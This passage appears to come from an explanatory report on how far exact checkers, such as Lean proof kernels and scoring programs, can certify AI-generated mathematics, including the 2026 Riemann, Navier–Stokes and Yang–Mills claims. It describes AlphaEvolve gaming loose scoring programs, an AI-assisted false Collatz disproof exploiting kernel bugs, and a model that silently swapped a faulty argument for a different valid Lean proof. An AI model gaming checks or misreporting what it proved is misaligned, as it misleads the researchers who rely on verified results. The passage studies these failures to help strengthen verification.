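Suppose an optimizer generates a billion candidates, one in a million is right, and the checker accepts all the right ones. It therefore accepts 1,000 right candidates, plus some wrong ones:

| False-acceptance rate f | Wrong candidates accepted | Share of accepted candidates that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 10,000,000 | 0.01% |
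| 1 in 10,000 | about 100,000 | 1% |
| 1 in a million | about 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in a billion | about 1 | 99.9% |
| 0 | 0 | 100% |

Even with a false-acceptance rate of only 1 in 10,000, 99% of what a checker accepts here is wrong. If the checkers in the table also missed nine out of ten correct candidates, the 99.9% would fall to 99%, but the 100% would stay the same. When f is zero, t cancels out of the formula, so missing correct candidates reduces the number of solutions found without making the accepted ones less reliable.

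Longer searches do not improve these shares. Iyengar considers a system that generates N candidates and returns one of the accepted ones at random. Its chance of returning a right answer is the share in the formula times the chance that the checker accepts anything, and more candidates increase only the second factor. He also shows that the system's chance of success is at most N × f lower than it would be with a checker that never accepts a wrong candidate. With f at 1 in 10,000 and 100 candidates, the difference is at most one percentage point, so a small trial may not reveal the problem. Over a million candidates, the same checker would accept about 100 wrong ones. Searches of this size are common, and a single program written by AlphaEvolve can try millions of constructions, according to Georgiev and colleagues.

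Stroebl and colleagues measured the effect on programming problems by letting language models try repeatedly until a program passed the tests. When they penalized wrong programs that passed, the best number of attempts was often below 10, even if computing was free. Problems that need many attempts tend to be hard, and a program that passes the tests for a hard problem is more likely to be wrong.

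The calculation assumes that the optimizer meets false acceptances only by chance, but an optimizer searches for whatever scores well. Suppose a checker has a bug that makes it accept any candidate containing a number too large for its memory format. If one in a billion random wrong candidates contains such a number, the measured false-acceptance rate is one in a billion. But once the optimizer finds one of these candidates, it proposes variations on it, and the checker accepts them all, so the false-acceptance rate among its new proposals is close to 100%. This is model exploitation with a faulty checker in place of the model. A low rate measured on random candidates therefore gives little protection, and the definition of soundness has to cover every x.

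The rate also depends on which model produces the candidates. On three sets of programming problems, Iyengar found that wrong programs from more capable models passed the tests more often. Stroebl and colleagues found that, among the programs that passed, a larger share were wrong when the model was weaker. The two findings are compatible because a weaker model also produces fewer correct programs.

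### Accepting a solution is different from finding one

With an exact evaluator, nobody has to restrict the set S of allowed designs to the support. But the evaluator can only check designs that the generator produces, and the generator may keep producing familiar ones.

Iyengar's analysis of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from 2024, shows how this limits a search. Across 128 mathematics problems, the model succeeded in an average of 27% of its attempts. If all the problems had been equally hard, ten attempts at each would have solved 96% of them. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems. These percentages assume a perfect checker, so better checking would not have raised them. The second model that Iyengar examined struggled with largely the same problems, so adding its attempts would have helped less than if it had struggled with different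 ones.

Georgiev and colleagues saw how much the generator matters when they asked AlphaEvolve for small examples of a certain type of point set. It failed to find one as small as mathematicians had already found. When they told it that this size was possible, it found several. They concluded that AlphaEvolve was best at combining standard ideas in ways nobody had had time to try, and probably the wrong tool for problems requiring a deep new insight.

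A pass-or-fail verdict also gives the generator little information about how to improve. A lock with six dials of ten digits has a million combinations. If it only opens or stays shut, a thief may have to try them all, but if each dial clicks at the right digit, 60 tries are enough. One of Georgiev and colleagues' problems was to arrange cylinders so that they all touch one another. A score based on the distances between the cylinders guided the search better than a count of the touching ones would have, because it also rewarded bringing cylinders closer before they touched.

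Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target*, a guide for AlphaEvolve users, separates guiding the search from checking correctness. A score that rises as solutions improve guides the search, while a strict correctness test rejects invalid candidates whatever their score. The score can come from a surrogate, a model that approximates the true score, because a sound test will reject any incorrect candidate the surrogate overrates. But a conservative surrogate, which gives unfamiliar designs low scores, can still keep the search from finding anything new. The optimizer avoids those designs, so they never reach the checker, even if it would have accepted them.

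### What does an accepted output establish?

Suppose a program checks a bridge design against the specification "no part exceeds its stress limit when a 40-tonne lorry crosses". Three separate questions bear on whether the bridge is safe:

- **Does the design meet the specification?** The program can answer this by calculating the stresses, with an error bound.
- **Does the specification express what people wanted?** They may also want the bridge to survive a storm, but nobody included wind. The program cannot detect the omission.
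- **Does the specification describe the world?** The stress limits may assume better steel than the builder uses. Someone has to test the steel.

Soundness concerns only whether the design meets the specification. In Philipp's system, a human reviews each specification to decide whether it expresses what was meant, but no human reviews the generated code or proofs. Definitions in proof assistants need the same review. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* gives the example of a definition that is supposed to describe integer multiplication but doesn't. A theorem that uses it can have a valid proof and still not mean what readers think. When an optimizer works towards a numerical score, the score also needs review, and *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) leaves it to mathematicians to design scores that reflect the mathematics they intend.

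Showing that a specification describes the world takes evidence. Li (2026) argues in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* that a passed test or proof check supports the claim that a candidate satisfies the stated constraints, but does not by itself support broad claims about nature. In pure mathematics, a valid proof of the intended statement is enough because the theorem makes no claim about the physical world. A proof about a bridge is only as reliable as the measurements behind its assumptions.

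## What new mathematics have proof checkers certified?

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859, and it had become the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. Nobody has read the whole proof. Mathematicians trust it because several proof checkers accepted it.

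The hypothesis is about the zeta function. For any number s greater than 1, this is the infinite sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers, which have the form a + bi, where i is the square root of −1 and a is the real part. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. It is also zero at infinitely many other points, and the hypothesis states that all of these have real part 1/2. If it is true, the number of primes below any given size stays close to a known estimate. A computer can locate these zeros one at a time, but it can never check them all, so only a proof can settle the question.

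Alpöge published a four-page note and a proof written in Lean. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* dates the start of his serious work to 6 October and the main breakthrough to 15 November. He chose the approach, and Claude supplied key steps in areas of mathematics he had not mastered. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, he warned in a footnote that his own summary of those areas "might make zero sense".

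The Lean code has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. Reading it at one line a second, eight hours a day, would take about 600 days.

### How volunteers checked the proof

**Compilation.** Lean checks the proofs in each file when compiling it. The Lean and Mathlib communities reported in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that dozens of people had compiled the whole library without errors within a day. They all obtained the same export file, which records the proof in a raw form that other checkers can read. The export contains no runnable code, so malicious commands hidden in the original files could not have interfered with those checkers.

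A library can compile without errors and still prove the wrong statement. Alpöge's proof uses the definition of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematics library. Under this definition, the hypothesis is that for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0 and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. The definition excludes 1 because the zeta function has no value there in ordinary mathematics, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere.

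*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described this formal statement 20 months before Alpöge's release, so nobody wrote it to suit his proof. Volunteers then made a file that contains the statement and imports only Mathlib. Two independent tools confirmed that the statement exactly matches the theorem Alpöge had proved.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, used one of these tools to check all five main theorems in the library, including the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. Dirichlet L-functions are sums like the zeta function but with a repeating pattern of coefficients, such as 1 − 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ − 1/7ˢ + …. The proof covers all of them, but not the wider families of L-functions for which mathematicians conjecture the same result.

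**The axioms.** Lean lets an author declare any statement to be an axiom. Someone could declare the Riemann Hypothesis an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on, and Sutherland found only the three standard ones, which noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* names:

- *propext*: two statements that imply each other are equal.
- *Classical.choice*: if a collection is not empty, a proof may pick an element from it.
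- *Quot.sound*: if a proof groups objects that count as equivalent, equivalent objects belong to the same group.

**The independent checkers.** Sutherland and others then ran separately written programs on the proof:

| Checker | How it differs from the others | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's official kernel | The standard checker | Accepted the export |
| nanoda | A separate kernel written in the language Rust | Accepted the export in 27 min 42 s |
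| con-leche | Comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false proof | Accepted the export in 3 min 15 s |
| con-ron | Comes with the same kind of proof | Accepted the export |
| lean4lean | Another separately developed checker | Accepted all 175,187 modules |

Five modules at first exceeded lean4lean's limit on computing steps, but they passed when Sutherland raised it. His own run of the official kernel on the full export was still running on 22 November, according to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), a Russian news report. However, the Lean and Mathlib communities had already listed that kernel among the checkers that had verified the export.

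Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one kernel is unlikely to appear in another written in a different language. However, all these programs apply the same rules of logic, so if the rules allowed someone to prove a falsehood, the checkers could all accept it. The correctness proofs for con-leche and con-ron show that neither can accept a false proof as long as set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is sound. The result could therefore be wrong only if set theory were flawed or several unrelated faults occurred in software or hardware.

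On 21 November, the two communities certified that the statement and the proof were correct. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*.

### What the Clay Institute still requires

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a proof of the hypothesis, and it has not yet decided whether to award the prize. Under its rules, a solution must appear in a refereed journal or an equivalent publication. At least two years must then pass, and mathematicians around the world must broadly accept the solution before a committee of experts considers an award. The only prize so far, for the Poincaré conjecture, came more than seven years after Grigori Perelman put his proof online (Naru News, *What are the Millennium Prize Problems*, 2026).

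On 4 December, the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) called the announcement of a formally verified proof a moment of "enormous historic significance". The institute conceded that formal verification was much less developed when it wrote the prize rules, but said that their principles, correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding", still hold. The checkers have addressed correctness, but according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), no journal had published a complete account that people can read as of December.

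### What happens to proofs without a formal version?

On the day of Alpöge's release, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil announced another claimed proof of the same hypothesis. Alessandro Masullo had written it without AI, in 940 pages of ordinary mathematical prose. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that Masullo had shared it with other mathematicians months earlier, but that they had not settled whether it was right.

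About ninety people and their AI coding agents then translated Masullo's argument into Lean. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) reports that by 30 November they had found 293 statements that were false as printed. Some may be slips that an author could repair. More seriously, the whole argument depends on a step equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis, so it assumes what it is supposed to prove.

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an AI model that it had not released to the public. Many came with Lean proofs, but others had only written arguments, and OpenAI warned that the results without a formal version could contain errors. McBurnett, who says he did not understand any of the proofs, downloaded all the Lean files and confirmed that they were internally consistent. Someone still has to compare each formal statement with the claim in the manuscript, but that takes far less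 reading than checking the proof.

Specialists have to follow the arguments in the other manuscripts themselves. Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis* describes mathematicians as "scrambling" to assess whether the hundreds of new results are correct and how significant they are.

Even a low error rate is a problem if mathematicians want to build on such work. Suppose 5% of the informal manuscripts are wrong and nobody knows which ones. If a new theorem relies on one manuscript, there is a 5% chance that the manuscript is wrong. If it relies on ten, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With formal proofs, the checker can examine the new theorem together with everything it depends on, so the risk does not build up this way.

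### AlphaEvolve's constructions

Many mathematical problems ask for an object, such as the largest set of points with some property, instead of a proof. Georgiev and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve, the system that repeatedly rewrites programs and keeps those that score well, on 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. For each problem, a program scored the objects AlphaEvolve constructed, for example by their size. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most of the problems and improved on it in several. In 2023, FunSearch, an earlier system from Google DeepMind, used a similar method to raise the record from 496 to 512 on a problem about sets of points with no three in a line.

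One of AlphaEvolve's improvements illustrates this kind of exact check. The *kissing number* is the largest number of equal balls that can touch a central ball of the same size without overlapping. It is 6 for discs in a plane and 12 for balls in ordinary space. The kissing number in 11 dimensions is unknown, but in 2025 AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 balls, one more than the previous record.

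The certificate is a list of 593 points with whole-number coordinates. Each point gives the direction from the centre of the central ball to the centre of one of the others. Two balls that touch the central one do not overlap if their directions are at least 60° apart. Any two points form a triangle with the centre. If the side between the points is at least as long as each of the other two sides, the angle at the centre is the largest in the triangle, so it must be at least 60°. A program checks this for all 175,528 pairs by comparing squared distances, which are whole numbers, so there are no rounding errors.

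This establishes that 593 balls fit, but not that 594 are impossible. AlphaEvolve may have missed a better arrangement, so ruling out 594 would require a proof that covers every possible arrangement.

A pattern claimed to hold for infinitely many cases also needs a proof, since the scoring program can test only some of them. Georgiev and colleagues obtained such a proof for a version of the Kakeya problem, which is to find the smallest set of points that contains a line in every direction. AlphaEvolve found a general construction. Deep Think, another Google AI system, proved that it works and derived a formula for its size, and a third system, AlphaProof, translated the proof into Lean.

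### Are the ideas new?

Before Alpöge's release, the mathematician Terence Tao said in a March interview, which Understanding AI quotes, that he expected a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis to need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between two areas that nobody had connected before.

Early reviewers said the proof's core idea carries methods from the Weil conjectures over to the integers, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. The Weil conjectures, which mathematicians proved decades ago, include a version of the Riemann Hypothesis for equations in finite number systems. In the same article, Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile said that a correct and understood proof would complete a partial dictionary between branches of mathematics, "something like a Rosetta Stone".

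Claude's best-documented contribution also builds on an existing technique. The proof uses a chain of *theta lifts*, which turn one highly symmetric function into another. Alpöge credits Claude with suggesting a chain of length √X, where X is a quantity in the argument. International Business Times' *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) cautions that this detail alone does not show how significant the method is.

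In August, Anthropic had similarly presented an earlier result of Claude's as an example of AI extending the reach of mathematicians' own ideas. Someone had asked Claude to resolve the Riemann Hypothesis, and it failed but found another new result about the zeta function.

Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, compares the proof to "Move 37", the move with which the program AlphaGo surprised expert Go players in 2016. He expects people to look back on the proof as the moment when AI overtook humans in mathematics. Within ten days, the company Axiom had extended the proof's method to versions of the hypothesis for whole families of number systems, though McBurnett notes that this work depends on three published theorems that nobody has yet formalized as part of it.

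A new combination of known methods can still lie far outside the support. The pieces of the proof may be familiar, but Understanding AI estimates that the proof's 17 million lines exceed all the Lean code that humans have written. A support constraint on individual techniques might have allowed the proof, but one on whole proofs would have excluded it. Alpöge needed neither constraint because the kernel could check whatever he and Claude produced.

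### Is a proof that nobody understands enough?

McBurnett quotes Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London and a prominent advocate of Lean, as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". According to International Business Times, the Oxford mathematician James Maynard was "super excited" about the result but called AI's authorship "slightly unsatisfying".

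De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and say that an argument counts as a proof only if people can share it, follow it and gain insight from it. They acknowledge that human mathematicians' proofs often contain gaps and small mistakes, and rely on background knowledge that readers share. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* likewise says that proofs give the highest degree of certainty and also impart understanding. The mathematician Eugenia Cheng, quoted in The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, compares the AI's Riemann proof to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest, which would be a great achievement in helicopter technology but not in mountaineering.

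These objections concern what mathematics is for and give no reason to doubt that the hypothesis is true. Mathematicians can use the theorem without knowing how its proof works. Hundreds or thousands of papers prove results by assuming the hypothesis, as Ken Ono, a mathematician who works with Axiom, points out in HeadTopics' *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ*, a report on interviews recorded before Alpöge's announcement. If those papers are otherwise correct, their results no longer need the assumption.

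In the same interviews, Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, said that a proof accepted by several kernels would be a major achievement even if nobody understood it at first. Researchers could then break it into parts and study them one at a time. Jordan Ellenberg of the University of Wisconsin–Madison disagreed, saying he would not consider 20 billion tokens (small chunks of text) of unreadable Lean code to be a proof of the hypothesis.

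Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto distinguished between a proof that is hard to understand because its author explains it badly and one so complex that nobody could read it in a lifetime. Much of the difficulty with Alpöge's proof seems to come from the way he and Claude wrote it. Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also using Claude, soon rewrote it in about 300,000 lines, making it roughly 58 times shorter. The reader who needed 600 days for the original could read this version in ten or eleven, though understanding it would be much harder.

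Several mathematicians are now writing explanations. Rubinstein directed three AI systems to produce a 265-page exposition, followed by a 45-page outline of the shorter proof. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University made a 73-page account with Claude and listed the steps that remain unchecked.

No kernel can check whether such an account explains the proof well, so people have to judge that by reading it. Tao calls AI's record at exposition "decidedly mixed", because AI tends to spend too long on trivial steps and rush through the interesting ones. He wants mathematicians to give more credit for explaining results and finding better proofs, and less for being first. But a better proof may not come soon. Mathematicians used a computer in 1976 to prove that four colours are enough for any map on a plane, and Tao says they still have no conceptually clear proof.

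## How can a wrong or irrelevant result pass an exact evaluator?

On 25 July 2026, four months before mathematicians relied on Lean to confirm the Riemann Hypothesis, Ramana Kumar published a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture that he had produced with AI assistance, and it passed Lean's checks. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1.

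### A faulty checker

The disproof was invalid, but Lean's kernel accepted it because of a bug that could also have let through a "proof" of the Collatz conjecture. According to Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the kernel's checks on one unusual kind of definition were incomplete, so a malicious program could get it to accept any statement.

Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's file to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it on 28 July. skybrian-links' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes Lean's developers as saying they had a fix ready within an hour. They released the corrected version the same day.

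The disproof had also passed nanoda, the separately written kernel that later checked the Riemann proof. Machine Logic's blog post *Why is it all in the kernel?* describes this as puzzling. According to the Lean developers, nanoda did not share the bug but had an unrelated one, and Kumar had shown that a single proof could exploit both. Nanoda's bug had been fixed by then, but only users with the latest version were protected.

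A second checker gives excellent protection against accidental errors. If each of two kernels wrongly accepts one flawed proof in a million, for unrelated reasons, both will accept the same flawed proof only once in a trillion. This calculation does not apply to someone who is looking for bugs, because they can write a proof that exploits one bug in each kernel. The second kernel only requires them to find one more bug.

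Sometimes a single bug is enough. In July and August 2026, Lean's developers fixed several more faults, which Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) and Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) describe:

| Fix released | Fault | Would another safeguard have caught it? |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July | A bug that a malicious program could use while running alongside the kernel | Yes, the recommended procedure for checking untrusted proofs |
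| 21 August | Answers that depended on which questions the kernel had handled earlier | Yes, nanoda rejected both false proofs |
| 21 August | A mistake in recognizing which expressions are statements | Nanoda accepted the false proof too, but the developers believe that another checker, lean4lean, does not have the bug |
| 21 August | Memory corruption on computers with a lot of memory | Yes, kernels that do not use Lean's runtime software |
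| 21 August | Errors in an outside library for arithmetic with large numbers | Yes, kernels that do not use the library |

Nanoda and Lean's kernel are separate programs in different languages, yet one false proof passed both using the same trick. Programmers who implement the same rules can make the same mistake, particularly where the rules are subtle. Adding checkers helps most when their developers worked independently and used different designs.

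A formally verified checker, such as con-leche or con-ron, gives a stronger guarantee because its correctness proof covers every input, including those an attacker constructs.

Lean can accept an invalid proof even if its kernel is sound, because other parts of it can fail. In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* showed Lean accepting a few nonsensical lines as a proof of the theorem. The security company had used GPT-5.6 to find the fault while testing a code-review method. The fault was in a function for cutting up text, outside the kernel, and Lean's developers have since patched it.

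Other proof assistants have these problems too. Machine Logic notes that people have found soundness bugs in many proof assistants, including Isabelle, one of Lean's main alternatives.

### Scoring code that is looser than the problem

A program can also work exactly as written and still test a weaker condition than the problem requires. Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon" in which AlphaEvolve found loopholes in their scoring programs instead of genuine solutions. Some of these programs tested a function only at selected points, like the earlier check of a curve at 11 points, and others relied on answers from cheap, unreliable language models. The researchers also saw searches drift towards trivial solutions they wanted to avoid.

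One of their problems can illustrate how large such a loophole can be. Draw two numbers independently from the same probability distribution on the interval from −1/4 to 1/4, and add them. The sum lies between −1/2 and 1/2. The task is to choose the distribution so that the sum is spread as evenly as possible, which means keeping the highest point of its probability density low. If f is the density of each number, the density of the sum at t is

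(f∗f)(t) = ∫ f(x) f(t − x) dx,

and the score is the largest value of this over all t. A uniform distribution scores 2. Before AlphaEvolve, mathematicians had brought the score down to 1.50992 and had proved that it cannot go below 1.28.

Suppose a scoring program calculates the density of the sum only at multiples of 0.01. An optimizer could then propose a density f that equals 1,000 between 0.0125 and 0.0135 and zero everywhere else. All the sums fall between 0.025 and 0.027, where the program has no test point. The program therefore calculates a density of 0 at every test point and reports a score of 0, although the true score is 1,000.

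Anyone who knew the proven limit of 1.28 would notice this mistake. But if only the top of a candidate's peak fell between two test points, the candidate might score 1.45, which would look like a new record.

Testing more points shrinks the loophole but does not close it. A better remedy is to require f to be a step function with steps of equal width. The density of the sum is then a straight line between neighbouring multiples of the step width, so its maximum is at one of those multiples. With 600 steps, 1,199 test points give the true maximum. If the step heights are fractions, the program can use exact arithmetic and avoid rounding errors. This rule excludes smooth curves, but narrow steps can approximate them closely, and the rule does not favour familiar shapes over unfamiliar ones.

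Rounding can also let a wrong result pass. A program that measured the distances between balls in rounded decimals might accept an arrangement in which two balls overlap very slightly. AlphaEvolve's arrangement of 593 balls in 11 dimensions avoids this problem because its coordinates are whole numbers, which can be checked without rounding.

A claim that covers infinitely many cases can be hard to check strictly. For the Kakeya problem, AlphaProof produced a Lean proof for sets in three dimensions, but Deep Think's proof for a four-dimensional construction was too difficult for AlphaProof to translate into Lean. There was also no exact formula to compare with the measured sizes, so Georgiev and colleagues had to check the four-dimensional proof by hand.

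### A correct theorem with an unchecked explanation

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down in finite time. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (8 September 2026), OpenAI announced that an internal AI system had proved that such a flow can break down. OpenAI released a written proof and a version in Lean.

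A month later, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, reported that the two versions do not match. One of their examples comes from a step in which the proof has to reverse a differentiation. It starts from a function F and finds the function N⁻¹F whose derivative in a certain direction is F. The proof then needs a limit on how large N⁻¹F and its derivatives can be. Write ‖F‖ₘ for the largest value that F or any of its derivatives up to order m reaches. The two versions state

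paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C · ‖F‖ₘ₊₄

Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K · ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

where C and K do not depend on F. To limit the first m derivatives of the result, the paper uses four extra derivatives of F and the Lean version uses five. The Lean estimate is weaker because it requires more information about F.

The extra derivative comes from the way each version adds up waves. Any such F is a sum of waves. If F has n derivatives of limited size, a wave of frequency k has a height of at most about k⁻ⁿ. Taking m derivatives multiplies this by kᵐ, and reversing the differentiation can multiply it by another factor of k. That leaves k⁻³ in the paper, where n is m + 4, and k⁻⁴ in Lean, where n is m + 5. Since F depends on two variables, the number of waves with a frequency near k grows in proportion to k, so the total is roughly the sum of 1/k² in the paper and of 1/k³ in Lean. Both sums are finite, so nothing here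 suggests that the paper's estimate is false, but the Lean theorem does not prove it.

Elsewhere, the paper bounds an effect of the pressure using only the size of a velocity term in a region. The bound in the corresponding Lean theorem also depends on how steeply that term changes, and its proof uses a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues consider the two bounds hard to compare.

They reproduced this kind of mismatch with a school-level claim, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, a "proof" based on the factorization (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asked for the same argument in Lean. The factorization is wrong, since at x = 0 it gives −1 instead of 1. The model returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factorization, (x + 1)(x − 1)². Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the proof might conclude that the original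 argument was right.

The usual procedure makes this outcome likely. An AI system revises its Lean code until Lean accepts it as a proof of the theorem, but Lean does not compare the code with the written argument. If the written argument contains a real error, a faithful translation cannot pass, so the system can succeed only by departing from the argument.

Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. Hansen also thinks the Lean code solves the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI responded that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. If so, the theorem is true, and a mathematician who only wants to use it can do so. The mismatch matters to people who study the paper to learn why the theorem holds, or who borrow one of its intermediate estimates. A researcher who needs the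 version with four extra derivatives cannot cite the Lean proof for it.

The remedy is to check those intermediate results as well. Someone can write the paper's estimate in Lean exactly as printed and ask for a proof of it, or the authors can correct the paper to say five. Bastounis and colleagues point out that having an AI system write a new paper from the Lean code does not avoid the problem, because someone still has to confirm that the new text describes the code correctly.

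They also argue that no computer program could translate every mathematical text faithfully. To resolve an ambiguity, a program may have to settle questions harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will ever stop. No algorithm can do that in every case. But this result is about all possible texts, so it doesn't prevent people from comparing a particular paper with its Lean version. Bastounis and colleagues did this for two estimates, though they found the work delicate and very time-consuming.

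Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* lists four questions that Kevin Buzzard has proposed asking about any proof that its authors describe as verified in Lean: whether the statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a flaw in Lean. None of these questions concerns the accompanying paper, so a result can pass all four while its written explanation remains unchecked.

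### What did OpenAI prove about Yang–Mills theory?

Buzzard's question about the right statement has proved hard to settle for another Millennium Prize problem, which concerns Yang–Mills theory. The theory generalizes the equations of electromagnetism, and physicists use it to describe the forces inside atomic nuclei. *Report on the Status of the Yang-Mills Millenium Prize Problem* (Douglas, 2004) gives the task as proving that the quantum version of the theory "exists and has a mass gap". A mass gap means that the lightest particle in the theory has a mass greater than zero. Existence is harder to define, because physicists use the theory successfully in calculations without a complete mathematical construction of it.

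On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory exists. The company also claimed to have constructed quantum chromodynamics, the theory of quarks, and "a unified completion of the Standard Model of particle physics". Five physicists, led by David Gross, assessed the material. They included Michael Douglas, who wrote the 2004 report, and Arthur Jaffe, who with Edward Witten wrote the official description of the prize problem.

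On 10 November, the assessors said they were satisfied with the proof for pure Yang–Mills theory, which leaves out particles such as quarks. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they had checked that the roughly million-line Lean code matched the existence part of the problem. They said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof. Witten called the result a "very important milestone" but guessed that a proof of the mass gap was still far off.

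In *The Shepherds Release the Flock* (Woit, 2026), Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, calls the claim that OpenAI has solved half of the prize problem "simply untrue". He objects that the proof establishes a weak form of existence, which Jaffe and Witten's official description excludes unless the author also proves properties of the resulting theory, such as a mass gap.

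Mathematicians can construct the theory by starting with a simplified version on a finite grid of points, then making the grid finer and larger. A *compactness* argument shows that some selection of these versions approaches a limit, but other selections may approach different limits. For example, in the sequence 1, −1, 1, −1, …, the odd-numbered terms approach 1 and the even-numbered terms approach −1, so the sequence as a whole doesn't settle on either. Head Topics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim* reports that the paper accompanying OpenAI's result acknowledges that it proves neither a unique limit as the grid grows without end nor a mass gap.

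Both sides agree that the full prize problem remains open, but they disagree about whether the theorem should be called the existence half of it. The wording of the official description supports Woit, but one of its two authors was among the assessors who accepted the result, and the other regards it as a milestone. More kernel checks cannot settle this disagreement, because they would only confirm again that the theorem follows from its definitions.

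The claim about the Standard Model looks weaker. Woit points out that OpenAI's construction has no Higgs field, the part of the Standard Model that gives many particles their mass. He also calls the assessments of this material and of quantum chromodynamics highly incomplete. OpenAI's announcement, which he quotes in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (Woit, 2026), did not say which "unified completion" it meant. The assessors released the full manuscript only about a month later, so outside experts could not compare the announcement with the AI system's text until then.

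The remedy is to agree on a formal statement before anyone tries to prove it. This helped with the Riemann Hypothesis, whose definition was already in Lean's shared library. Reservoir's *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, a public collection of formal statements, shows how much work it can take to get them right. In April 2026, its maintainers closed a loophole in their Navier–Stokes statement involving a vacuous condition, one that holds only because it applies to nothing. In June, they removed a version that joined several alternatives with "or", which can be risky because a proof need not show which alternative holds. That version came back in July, and they removed it again in September. An independent review that month found more errors, including one in the Yang–Mills statement.

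### How do these faults differ from a surrogate's errors?

When the farmer measured a score of 15 at x = 3, she learned that her line was wrong there, but she still had to guess the scores of all the designs she had not tried. Another measurement would have improved her guess without showing where the next large error was. A surrogate's errors come from missing data, so it has no separate faulty part to replace.

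A bug in a kernel is a mistake in particular lines of code. Once the developers correct those lines, the fix applies to every later proof, including proofs unlike any the kernel has checked before. They can also rerun old proofs to see whether any relied on the bug, which can be quick even for a proof as long as one of the Riemann Hypothesis would be. A scoring program that computes the true maximum of a staircase function does so for every staircase, and correcting a formal statement fixes it for everyone who later tries to prove it. None of these repairs requires a support constraint.

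The repairs depend on someone noticing the fault. In the summer of 2026, people using AI systems found or demonstrated several bugs in Lean's kernel within about a month, including some that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found with the company's internal models. These people were looking for bugs and reported them. An optimizer rewarded for each accepted proof gains as much from exploiting a bug as from a valid argument, and the reward does not encourage it to report the bug. As with the false-acceptance rates calculated earlier, a checker's record on ordinary proofs is poor evidence of how it will perform against such an optimizer.

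Faults are easier to notice when they produce an implausible result. People will immediately scrutinize a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, or a score of 0 where mathematicians have proved a minimum of 1.28. They have less reason to look for a bug in a false proof of a statement that everyone already believes, or behind a score that only slightly beats the record.

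## How far do exact checks reach in software and digital hardware?

A program's code and the rules of its programming language determine what it returns for every input. A proof checker can therefore certify a program much as it certifies a theorem, if someone has stated exactly what the program should do, but most programmers run tests instead.

### Tests and proofs for a sorting routine

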